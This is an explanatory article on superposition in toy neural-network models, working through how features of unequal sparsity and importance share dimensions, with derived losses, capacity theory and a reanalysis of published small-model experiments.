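# Superposition in toy models when features differ in sparsity and importance

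## The toy model and the question about unequal features

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, and the length of that list is its number of dimensions. A feature is an independent property of the input, such as a passage being in French, a photograph containing a floppy ear, or a word referring to a particular person. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, commonly assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. If feature i has the value x_i and the direction W_i, the activation vector is the sum of x_i W_i over all features, and a dot product with W_i reads the feature back.

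That reading is exact when the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions. It has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Their number grows exponentially with m, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the best-known demonstration of superposition, from the AI company Anthropic. Using these directions causes interference, the error that one active feature adds to the reconstruction of another because their directions overlap. If features are rare, two of them are seldom active together, so there is little interference. The gain can be large, since the world contains many more useful properties than any layer has neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence. Such a person presumably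 turns up in fewer than one in a million tokens, the word fragments that these models read, so a dimension reserved for that person would go unused almost all the time.

Superposition makes a network much harder to understand. Individual neurons become "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, so examining neurons one by one no longer yields a list of what the network represents. Elhage and colleagues wanted such a list for safety reasons, because a claim that a model will never deliberately deceive is much easier to support if one can enumerate all its features. Superposition also makes simpler methods less reliable. For example, the angle between two activation vectors, a common measure of similarity, can mislead when unrelated features have overlapping directions.

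Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The survey's definition of superposition therefore requires that the feature directions overlap and that a decoder exists that recovers each feature to a stated accuracy.

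The smallest case stores two independent features in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This arrangement, with the features in opposite directions, is called an antipodal pair. A decoder estimates the first feature as the positive part of h and the second as the positive part of −h. It is right whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active, which happens with probability p², they cancel and the decoder misses both. The total expected squared error is therefore 2p², compared with p for keeping one feature and always reporting 0 for the other. At p = 0.05 these errors are 0.005 and 0.05, and the pair has the lower error for every p below one half. Reporting the dropped feature's average value instead of 0 is a fairer comparison. It reduces the error to p(1 − p), and the pair then has the lower error only for p below one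 third. Shi and colleagues also calculate that a purely linear decoder on the same pair leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are.

### The ReLU output model

Elhage and colleagues built a small network that learns such arrangements without being explicitly trained to. Its input is a vector x of n numbers, and each coordinate x_i is a feature. Feature i is zero with probability S_i, called its sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Its firing probability is p_i = 1 − S_i; features with high p_i are called dense and those with low p_i sparse. In the basic setting the features are independent. The uniform distribution was an arbitrary choice, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, and an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

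The network first squeezes the n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx

Column i of the matrix W is the direction W_i. The network then tries to recover the input with the same matrix, transposed, plus a bias b:

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero. Using one matrix for both steps removes any ambiguity about which direction belongs to which feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimise a weighted squared error, summed over inputs and features:

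L = Σₓ Σᵢ I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. It reflects how real tasks depend on some features more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector helps a great deal in telling dog breeds apart, while other features barely change the result.

Everything turns on the ReLU. Without it the network is linear, and with equally sparse features it learns the m most important ones and ignores the rest, much as principal component analysis would. Elhage and colleagues explain this by writing the linear model's loss, up to constants, as two competing sums:

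Σᵢ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The second is the interference, and in a linear model it always cancels the benefit of going beyond m features. Now put the ReLU back and consider an input in which only feature i is active, with value 1. The interference term becomes

Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

When the bias is zero, a negative overlap between two feature directions causes no error if only one of the features is active, because the ReLU turns the inactive feature's negative value into zero, which is the correct output. Two features can therefore share a dimension with little error by pointing in opposite directions, as long as they are rarely active together.

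For a feature that the model does not represent, a positive bias outputs the feature's average value, p_i/2 under the uniform distribution, which is the best constant guess. For features in superposition, a negative bias pushes small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it. The negative bias also shrinks the true signal, but longer weight vectors compensate for this in trained models.

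### Measuring what the model has stored

The length of a feature's direction, ‖W_i‖, is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The squared lengths add up to the squared Frobenius norm, ‖W‖²_F, which is therefore roughly the number of features represented. Dividing m by this number gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

An average conceals how the features divide the space among themselves. For that, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined the capacity of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that it gets to itself:

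C_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σⱼ (W_i · W_j)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i itself. Elhage and colleagues had called the same quantity feature dimensionality, and multiplying the numerator and denominator of their formula by ‖W_i‖² gives this one.

If no other direction overlaps W_i, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the feature has capacity 1 and a dedicated dimension. In an antipodal pair, the two directions are 1 and −1, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees have dot products of −1/2 with one another, which gives each feature capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A feature that the model ignores has capacity 0 by convention. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities of all features sum to at most m, so once the total reaches m, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

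Capacity describes the geometry of the feature directions and does not measure how well the model reconstructs a feature. In the triangle, the decoder is perfect when one feature is active. But if all three are active with equal values, their directions sum to zero, so the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input and no decoder could tell the two apart. How much this matters depends on how often the features are active together, which capacity does not measure.

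### What happens when all features are equally rare

In the 2022 baseline results, a model has two dimensions in which to store five features of varying importance. When trained on dense data, it gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores the four most important features as two antipodal pairs and drops the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon, and each feature has a capacity of 2/5.

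Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models, which they trained with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20 dimensions, at a range of sparsity levels. On dense data, the models represented only the most important features, one per dimension. As all features became sparser together, the less important ones entered superposition first, as antipodal pairs, and the most important ones followed only at higher sparsity.

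To isolate the geometry, "Toy Models of Superposition" also studied models with 400 features in 30 dimensions, all equally important and equally sparse. As sparsity rose, the number of dimensions per feature fell unevenly, staying at 1 and later at 1/2, the value for antipodal pairs, over a wide range of sparsity. The capacities of individual features clustered at a handful of fractions, each matching a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a solid with eight corners). Groups of features with different shapes occupied subspaces at right angles to each other, so the groups did not interfere.

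Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results, in comments that accompany the paper, so there is little doubt about how the toy model behaves. It is less certain how well the results apply to real networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but thought the tidy shapes might be at least partly specific to the toy model.

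### The case that the baseline leaves out

The model's definition gives each feature its own sparsity S_i, but Elhage and colleagues mostly set all the sparsities equal because identical features are easier to reason about and leave fewer quantities to vary. They did vary importance, which fell geometrically from feature to feature, as 0.7^i in the model with 20 features and as 0.9^i in the one with 80. The main exception to equal sparsity was an experiment that changed the firing probability of one feature in a pentagon. They expected superposition in real networks to be non-uniform and wrote that they were far from a comprehensive theory of its geometry.

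Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, included this question in a list of 200 open problems written mainly for people entering the field. Problem 4.4 is to find out what happens to the ReLU output model when sparsity is non-uniform. Nanda suggests trying one class of fairly common features and another of very rare ones. He graded the problem B on a scale from A to D, meaning a beginner could approach it but should expect at least several weeks of work. The public *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which tracks progress on the list, shows one piece of existing work under 4.4, a post on the forum LessWrong.

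Problem 4.2, graded B to C, involves unequal importance in a different network, the absolute value model, which is also from the 2022 paper. In this model, the inputs can be negative, the hidden layer has its own ReLU, and the network must output |x_i| instead of x_i, so it has to compute with its features as well as store them. Nanda proposed replicating this model and then trying the variations that Elhage and colleagues had applied to the ReLU output model, including uniform versus non-uniform importance. The 2022 paper's main absolute value experiment, with 100 features and 40 neurons, already used non-uniform importance, set to 0.8^i.

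In problem 4.4, common and rare features compete for the same m dimensions, so the baseline results for each class in a separate model may not carry over. The common features might take dedicated dimensions, as features do in a dense model, while the rare ones share the remaining space. A common feature might also share a dimension with a rare one. The experiments on importance don't directly answer the question, because a feature's frequency affects how often it interferes with other features as well as how much it contributes to the loss.

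In July 2024, Nanda stopped recommending the list as a reliable source of problems to work on, because he thought work on sparse autoencoders had substantially changed which problems in this area matter. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a first one. It learns a large set of directions and approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that these directions correspond to the first network's features. Nanda's caution was about research priorities and did not answer problem 4.4. If anything, sparse autoencoders have made that problem more pressing, because researchers can use them to count how often candidate features fire in real data.

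Some features fire far more often than others. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), a study of image retrieval, used a sparse autoencoder on seven image collections, including birds, cars and food. Between 0.25% and 1.83% of the active dictionary entries fired in more than half of the images, and the great majority were rare enough to help tell images apart. For text, *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that firing frequencies roughly follow a power law, with a steeper drop among the rarest entries. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite that generates artificial features to evaluate sparse autoencoders, uses unequal firing probabilities by default, on the grounds that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. Unequal probabilities affect how an autoencoder trains because very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate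 the reconstruction loss.

The frequencies were measured for dictionary entries, and an autoencoder can split one of the network's features into several entries. The measurements are therefore better evidence that feature frequencies differ widely than they are of the exact frequency curve. Elhage and colleagues considered the importance and sparsity curves of real models the most important properties to know if one takes the toy model seriously, and they listed estimating those curves among their open questions.

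## What closed-form theory predicts

The simplest case in which features compete for space has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues fixed the first feature's importance at 1, then varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the firing probability, which was the same for both features, from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. Depending on the setting, the models ignored the second feature, stored it in an antipodal pair with the first, or gave it the whole dimension and ignored the first. The borders between these three regions looked mostly sharp.

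Elhage and colleagues also calculated a similar map. They compared three natural weight matrices: [1, 0] keeps only the first feature, [0, 1] keeps only the second, and [1, −1] stores both as a pair. They worked out the loss of each as a function of importance and firing probability, and marked which was lowest. Where two of the loss curves cross, the best arrangement switches abruptly from one matrix to another, and the lowest achievable loss has a kink. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

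### Two features with different frequencies

Both maps assume that the two features fire equally often. Giving each feature its own firing probability takes only a little more algebra. The losses that follow are direct calculations from the model's definition, not published results.

With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the model outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for the first feature and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for the second. If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, the larger value comes out too small by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller value comes out as zero, so each error equals the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two independent uniform values averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p₁p₂. The pair's expected loss is therefore

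p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6

If the model drops feature i instead, the best it can do is output the feature's average value. Its loss is then the feature's variance times its importance:

I_i(p_i/3 − p_i²/4)

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, give the general form of this expression for other distributions of the active values.

The loss from dropping a feature rises with its frequency p_i until p_i = 2/3, where the loss equals I_i/9. It then falls to I_i/12 for a feature that is always active, because the average value is then a fairly good guess. Dropping an always-active feature therefore adds no more loss than dropping an equally important one that is active a third of the time.

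Comparing the two expressions, storing both features beats dropping feature 2 when

p₁(1 + I₁/I₂) < 2 − 3p₂/2

For identical features, this means a firing probability below 4/7. In the earlier example of an antipodal pair, where active features always had the value 1, the same comparison with the average-value guess gave a threshold of one third. Two active features cancelled completely in that example, whereas two values drawn from a uniform distribution almost never do.

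The frequency of feature 2 hardly affects this condition. When p₂ is small, the right-hand side is close to 2 whatever the exact value of p₂. Making feature 2 rarer shrinks the loss from dropping it and the interference from keeping it by nearly the same factor. Lowering its importance, by contrast, reduces the benefit of keeping it without reducing the damage it does to feature 1.

Importance and frequency are not interchangeable. For example, suppose both features have importance 1 and fire with probability 0.2. The loss is 0.013 if the model stores them as a pair and 0.057 if it drops feature 2. If feature 2 becomes ten times rarer, these losses fall to 0.0013 and 0.0066, so the pair is still much better. If feature 2 instead becomes ten times less important, the losses are 0.0073 for the pair and 0.0057 for dropping feature 2, so dropping it is better.

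### Three features in two dimensions

With a second dimension, it also matters which features share a dimension. Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of a third feature and compared four arrangements: dropping the third feature, dropping one of the others, pairing the third with one of the others, and pairing the other two so that the third has its own dimension. The LessWrong post *toy models of superposition simplified by hand* works through a case where one of the three features matters more than the others. That feature gets its own dimension, and the other two form an antipodal pair in the second dimension.

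Frequency can have the same effect. Take three features of importance 1, one dense with p = 0.5 and two sparse with p = 0.01. Direct calculation, with directions of length 1 and a bias only for dropped features, gives these expected losses:

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Dense feature alone, sparse features paired | 0.000033 |
| All three in a triangle | 0.0013 |
| Dense feature paired with a sparse one, other sparse feature alone | 0.0017 |
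| One sparse feature dropped, the other two alone | 0.0033 |
| Dense feature dropped, sparse features alone | 0.10 |

The dense feature gets its own dimension because pairing it with a sparse feature would add fifty times as much loss as pairing the two sparse ones, which is exactly the ratio of the firing probabilities. The loss from a pair is proportional to the product of the two features' frequencies and to the sum of their importances. If the three features were equally frequent and one was fifty times as important as the others, pairing it with one of them would add only 25.5 times as much loss as pairing the other two.

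Dense features do not always get dedicated dimensions, however. Suppose the model has a second dense feature, making two dense and two sparse features, but still only two dimensions. Giving each dense feature its own dimension then means dropping both sparse ones, for a loss of 0.0066. Pairing each dense feature with a sparse one halves the loss to 0.0033. Pairing the two dense features together and the two sparse features together gives a loss of 0.083, because the two dense features are active together in a quarter of all inputs.

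In the first case, two sparse features can share the spare dimension. The second case has no spare dimension, but a rare feature seldom interferes with a dense one that shares its dimension. If the features are equally important, sharing is better than dropping the rare feature as long as the dense feature's firing probability is below 1 − 3p/4, where p is the rare feature's firing probability. At p = 0.01, that limit is above 0.99. Either possibility raised by Nanda's problem, dedicated dimensions for common features or mixed pairs, can therefore be the best of these simple arrangements, depending on how many features are in each class and how often they fire.

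### Arrangements that the comparison leaves out

Such calculations rank only the arrangements that someone thought to include. For example, the 2022 comparison for three features omitted the triangle, although triangles appear in larger trained models. Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, avoided this limitation for two features in one dimension. He derived the exact expected loss for every choice of the two weights, in a version of the model without biases, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He treated the inactive part of each feature's distribution as a spike at zero, and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over the inputs that make its argument positive.

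Many of the best solutions resembled the standard three, though sometimes with weights of different sizes. In a new solution, both weights are close to 1/√2 and have the same sign, so the hidden value is proportional to the sum of the two features and the model cannot distinguish them. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime and found it when the features are dense and both are important. Elhage and colleagues had not realised that uncorrelated features could produce such a solution.

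The exact loss also explains why the 2022 map is blurry where the three regions meet, since the best weights can shift smoothly as sparsity changes. At some settings the loss has two separate minima. Near a phase change, training can reach the better one from a much smaller range of starting points than the worse one, so a trained model may end up in the wrong arrangement. Shi and colleagues similarly caution that the map from trained models shows the solutions training reached, which may not be the best possible.

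The confused solution, which stores the sum of two features, is unlikely to overturn the results for unequal frequencies. When both features have frequency p and importance 1, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and outputting that feature's average. McGrath's version has no bias, so dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, and storing the sum can be the best solution. When the features fire with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, storing the sum with equal weights of 1/√2 gives a loss of 0.084, about fifty times that of the antipodal pair.

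### Capacity as a budget

Listing arrangements becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Scherlis and colleagues instead treated capacity as a fixed total of m dimensions to divide among the features, and asked how much the loss would fall if a feature received slightly more.

At the optimum, this marginal gain must be the same for all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, moving a little capacity from a feature with a lower gain to one with a higher gain would reduce the loss. A feature gets a dedicated dimension if its marginal gain is above the common level even at full capacity, and no capacity if its gain is below that level even at zero capacity. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that each permitted division of the budget can be achieved by some weight matrix.

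Superposition then depends on whether capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra unit of capacity helps a feature less than the last, the best allocation spreads capacity across features. If returns increase, the best allocation gives each feature either full capacity or none, so no features share dimensions.

To turn this into formulas, Scherlis and colleagues used a different toy model. Its target is a single number, the weighted sum of squares

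y = Σᵢ v_i x_i²

where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the output is the total of these squares plus a bias. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best bias, the expected squared error is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum measures how far the network is from giving each feature its proper weight, and the second measures interference. The kurtosis k is the average of x_i⁴. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and larger for features that are usually near zero but occasionally large. A feature that is uniform on an interval centred on zero when active, and zero otherwise, has k = 9/(5p). Rare features therefore have high kurtosis, which makes interference add relatively less to the loss.

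For k above 3, the optimal capacity is

C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with results below 0 replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. The constant λ is the same for all features and makes the capacities add up to m. For k of 3 or less, returns do not diminish, and the m most important features get a dimension each. With the uniform distribution just described, sharing therefore requires a firing probability below 0.6.

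In an example with six features, three dimensions and k = 10 (p = 0.18), five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. If V = 1, every feature gets half a dimension. At V = 1.5, the sixth feature has a capacity of 0.80 and the others have 0.44 each. The sixth feature gets a full dimension once V reaches about 1.9, and nothing if V is below about 0.32. As the features become rarer, the upper threshold approaches 2.5 and the lower one approaches zero, so the sixth feature shares dimensions over a wider range of V. At k = 3, both thresholds equal 1, and the feature goes directly from being ignored to having its own dimension. These values of V are not directly comparable with the importances in the ReLU output model, because ignoring a feature here increases the loss in proportion to v_i², not v_i.

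### How far the capacity theory carries over

The formula solves the quadratic model for features of unequal importance but not unequal sparsity, because it assumes that all features have the same distribution and therefore the same k. Letting k differ between features looks manageable, since the loss separates into one term per feature once the capacities are known. But Scherlis and colleagues did not carry out this extension, and the result would still describe a network that computes a sum using quadratic activations, not one that recovers its inputs through a ReLU.

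That difference matters even when all features are equally frequent. In the quadratic model, capacity changes steadily with importance. When Scherlis and colleagues computed the same kind of map for Anthropic's model, capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because the features formed antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, Anthropic's model kept features in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other, which the quadratic model never did.

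The losses for pairs suggest why. If one of six features takes a whole dimension, the other five must share two dimensions, and pairs alone can represent only four of them. At p = 0.01, dropping a feature of importance 1 adds more loss than making the important feature share a dimension, unless the important one matters about 200 times as much. A better arrangement of the other five features would lower that figure. Scherlis and colleagues give a related geometric explanation. Anthropic's model forms small groups of features, and the capacities in each group must add up to a whole number. The quadratic model puts all its shared features into one large group, so it can divide capacity among them arbitrarily finely.

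One part of the capacity theory holds in the ReLU output model. For *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 such models with 1,024 identical features, 16 to 512 dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The features' capacities added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions, so the models used nearly all their available capacity. They also proved that when a model uses all of its capacity, the features divide into groups in mutually orthogonal subspaces, and each feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length within its group. This theorem concerns only the weight matrix, so it would also apply to features of unequal frequency, but it cannot predict which features will share a group or how much capacity each will get.

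Other exact results mostly avoid the problem by assuming that all features are alike. *The Persian Rug* (2024) analyses large autoencoders whose features all have the same distribution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) derives a closed-form loss for the limit of extreme sparsity, where exactly one feature is active at a time and all features are equally likely to be active. Even in that limit, unequal frequencies would not be equivalent to unequal importance.

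In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds on how much superposition can reduce the loss. Their model replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as a cube, and has no bias. For very rare features and a cubic activation, the achievable reduction grows as the cube of the number of dimensions, compared with linear growth without superposition. This main result assumes that all features are equally important and equally sparse. A second, looser bound holds for any pattern of sparsity, including unequal frequencies, but it limits only the total reduction in loss and does not determine which features a model should store. The large-model approximation by Guo and colleagues allows firing probabilities to follow a power law and predicts which features a model will represent.

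## What small trained models show

Training a model shows which arrangement it reaches, even if no one has calculated that arrangement's loss. Researchers have tested unequal sparsity in small models mainly by changing one feature while holding the others fixed, or by giving every feature its own firing probability.

### One feature rarer or denser than the rest

Elhage and colleagues trained models to store five equally important features in two dimensions. Four features fired with probability 0.05, and the probability of the fifth varied. When the fifth also fired with probability 0.05, the features formed a regular pentagon in the best solution.

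The other four directions moved away from the fifth feature's direction as that feature became denser, and toward it as the feature became rarer. The pentagon stretched smoothly until the fifth feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, at a firing probability of about 0.02. Beyond that point, the best solution arranged the four common features as two antipodal pairs at right angles and did not represent the fifth.

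The earlier loss formulas for pairs and dropped features help to explain the switch. If the model stores two pairs and drops the fifth feature, which fires with probability p₅, its expected loss is

2(0.05)²/3 + p₅/3 − p₅²/4

The first term comes from the pairs and stays at 0.0017. The rest is the loss from dropping the fifth feature, which shrinks almost in proportion to p₅. The total falls from 0.0177 at p₅ = 0.05 to 0.0082 at p₅ = 0.02. The pentagon's loss falls more slowly because part of it comes from interference among the four common features, which occurs even when the fifth is inactive. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature causes some positive interference in its neighbours.

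Rarity therefore matters more in the pentagon than it did for two features in one dimension, where it hardly affected whether a feature was worth storing. A rare feature in an antipodal pair causes interference only when it fires, but including one in the pentagon forces the other features into an arrangement where they interfere more with each other, even when the rare feature is inactive.

Each shape has its own loss curve, and the two curves cross at the switch, so this is a first-order phase change like those in the two-feature map. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, does not easily move from one shape to the other. A run can end in a pentagon where two pairs would give a lower loss, or the reverse. Elhage and colleagues fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. They also plotted the worse solutions, which let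 them follow each curve past the crossing. They warned anyone repeating the experiment that two hidden dimensions are much harder to optimise than three.

### Four patterns of unequal sparsity

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, took up Nanda's problem 4.4 directly. Jain also used five features in two dimensions, but gave each feature its own sparsity, in four scenarios:

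- **Important features dense:** the most important feature fires most often, and frequency falls with importance.
- **Important features sparse:** the most important feature fires least often, and frequency rises as importance falls.
- **Random sparsity:** frequency is unrelated to importance.
- **Equal importance:** only sparsity varies, increasing steadily from the first feature to the last.

Jain trained eight models in each scenario, changing only the random seed. The most any model represented was four of the five features, and many represented only three.

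When the important features were dense, they tended to get dedicated dimensions, while less important ones were in superposition. When the important features were sparse, no feature had a dedicated dimension. Random sparsity gave a mixture of the two. When all features were equally important, almost every represented feature was in superposition, but the models did not represent the few densest features. Jain had expected the opposite and had no clear explanation.

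The theory predicts the contrast between the first two scenarios. Suppose a model has one dimension for two features, with importances 1 and 0.25, and one of them fires with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.05. Storing them as an antipodal pair gives a loss of 0.0052 whichever is more frequent. If the important feature is the frequent one, dropping the other gives a lower loss of 0.0040, so the important feature should have the dimension to itself. If the important feature is the rare one, storing the pair is the best option, because dropping the important feature gives a loss of 0.016 and dropping the other gives 0.026.

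Jain concluded from the equal-importance scenario that importance affects whether a feature gets a dedicated dimension more than sparsity does. The experiment can't establish this in general, because which one has the larger effect depends on how widely each varies. In the earlier calculation with three equally important features, a large enough difference in frequency gave the dense feature its own dimension.

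### How many features the models represent

Jain asked whether a model with non-uniform sparsity will always lose some features. The pentagon experiment had already shown that this doesn't always happen, because the model kept all five features when one was moderately rarer than the others. The limit of four features must therefore come from Jain's particular sparsities and importances, or from training runs that missed the best solution.

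To check the result at a larger scale, Jain trained models with 80 features in 20 dimensions and used the Frobenius norm of W to estimate how many features they represented. The post does not include the squares in the last column below.

| Scenario | Frobenius norm | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sparsity | 7.55 | 57 |
| Important features sparse | 6.60 | 44 |
| Equal importance | 6.43 | 41 |
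| Random sparsity | 5.75 | 33 |
| Important features dense | 4.98 | 25 |

The squared norm approximates the number of features a model stores. A model with 20 dimensions can store 20 features without interference, so a well-trained one should have a squared norm of at least about 20. Jain's values are lower than that, so they must be unsquared. Squaring them gives estimates of roughly 25 to 44 features with non-uniform sparsity and 57 with uniform sparsity.

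Even the squared norm gives only a rough count of represented features, because features in superposition can have directions longer than 1. Bal (2026) reproduced the toy model with several seeds per setting in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. With 160 equally important features in 20 dimensions, at 99% sparsity, the squared lengths averaged about 1.40. If the directions in Jain's uniform model had similar lengths, its squared norm of 57 would correspond to about 41 features. Dedicated features have squared lengths near 1, so the correction should be smallest in the scenario where important features are dense. The model in that scenario probably represents far fewer features than the uniform model, but the smaller differences between scenarios in the table are less certain.

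The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Jain describes the uniform model as the "instance of lowest sparsity", which probably means the model with the lowest firing probability, and so the highest sparsity. The literal reading, the densest model in the series, is unlikely because a dense model would store one feature per dimension and have a norm of about 4.5. If the non-uniform models drew their sparsities from the same range, their features fired more often on average than those in the baseline. That alone would reduce the number of features they represent, as the 2022 experiments with equal sparsity showed.

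Jain does not give firing probabilities or say that the averages matched in the post, the slides (*Experiments with Mechanistic Interpretability*), or the captions of a supplement (*Non Uniform Sparsity Experiment Figures*). The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of unequal frequencies from that of a higher average frequency. Guo and colleagues held the average fixed in much larger models and found that unequal frequencies delay full representation as width increases, so Jain's conclusion may still be right about the direction of the effect.

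The table gives the largest norm among the eight models in each non-uniform scenario, but the norm of only one uniform model. This choice favours the non-uniform models, so it can't have created the gap. But the model with the largest norm doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss. Jain reports no losses and does not mention choosing runs by loss, even though the five-feature models have the same shape that Elhage and colleagues found hard to optimise. Some of the models with three features may have missed a better solution with four.

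Training time could matter too. Bal trained models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough to give each feature its own dimension. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 steps, but all of them had dedicated dimensions after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the model learns them slowly. Short training could therefore have exaggerated the sharing among rare, important features in Jain's experiments. It is less likely to explain the missing dense features, which supply the most training signal.

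### Why a model might drop its densest features

The equal-importance result seems at first to contradict the pentagon experiment, in which the model gave a feature more room as it became denser and dropped it only when it became rare. Guo and colleagues also found that large models represent the most frequent features first.

Two commenters on Jain's post offered explanations. mgfcatherall suggested that dense features take up too much room because they interfere with others so often, and that the space needed for two of them might hold five sparser ones. Jake Ward suggested that if a feature is present in nearly every input, the model can predict it with the bias and needs no direction for it. Jain thought this possible but wondered why it happened only when all features were equally important.

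The loss formulas can be used to test both ideas. Suppose a model has two dimensions for five equally important features, one of which is always active. The other four are active with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in one version, and a tenth as often in another. The table compares the two main options, each with its best choice of pairs and with the bias outputting the average of any dropped feature. These are direct calculations, not published results.

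| Arrangement | Others moderately common | Others ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Always-active feature dropped, others in two pairs | 0.157 | 0.084 |
| Always-active feature alone, two others paired, two dropped | 0.200 | 0.017 |

When the other features are moderately common, dropping the densest one is better than any other combination of single features, antipodal pairs and dropped features. The result is much like Jain's, with four of the five features represented, all in superposition, and the densest missing. When the others are rare, the dense feature should have its own dimension. The pentagon experiment started from a firing probability of 0.05, so it tested mostly rare features, and both results can be right.

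Both commenters' explanations are needed. Dropping an always-active feature adds 1/3 to the loss without a bias but only 1/12 with one. Without biases, dropping it in the moderately common case would give a total loss of 0.407, compared with 0.233 for giving it a dimension, so the model should keep it. Even with the bias, dropping the feature leaves some error because its strength varies between 0 and 1. The model drops it only because using the space for other features reduces the loss more. For example, storing a pair of features that each fire 40% of the time reduces the loss by 0.133, while storing any single feature reduces it by at most 0.111.

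This also suggests an answer to Jain's question about importance. Dropping the densest features adds much more loss when they are the most important. If they are the least important, a model that drops them appears to be discarding unimportant features, as expected.

The explanation works only if Jain's densest features fired in a large share of inputs and many of the others were moderately common, which can't be checked without the firing probabilities. The order of the features is also in some doubt, because the post describes steadily increasing sparsity in this scenario, whereas the slides describe random sparsity. The uniform baseline also seems to be mislabeled, with sparsity and firing probability swapped. If the same mistake reversed the order here, the missing features were the rarest ones, as in the pentagon experiment. However, the two scenarios that tie sparsity to importance,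 one in each direction, match the theory's predictions as labeled, which is some evidence against a general mix-up.

The learned biases would resolve much of this. The best bias for a dropped feature is p_i/2, which is close to 0.5 if the feature is almost always active but only 0.025 if it is active 5% of the time. The biases of the missing features would therefore show whether those features were the densest. A bias of zero or below on a missing dense feature would suggest that training had failed, because the model would be outputting zero for a feature that is usually active.

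A well-trained model should output the average value of any feature it drops, so a bias close to that average would not prove that the model dropped the feature because of the bias. Retraining the models with all biases fixed at zero would be a further test. If the dense features then regained their directions, Ward's explanation would be an essential part of the answer.

### Importance that depends on context

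Features can also differ in when they matter. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tested this with 20 independent, equally sparse features in 10 dimensions. Each input is imagined to come from either a comedy or a tragedy. Ten features matter only in comedies and the other ten only in tragedies, but all 20 are active equally often in both. One might expect features that never matter at the same time to share dimensions.

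They did not do so any more than other features. The models represented roughly 16 to 18 features whether importance depended on context or stayed fixed, with three seeds for each version. Features from the same group interfered with each other as readily as features from different groups. A commenter pointed out that the task is equivalent to one with fixed importances. The context is independent of the input, and the model never sees it, so the expected loss is

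Σᵢ E[I_i] · E[(x_i − x'_i)²]

Only the average importance of each feature enters this formula. An irrelevant feature that fires still interferes with a relevant one.

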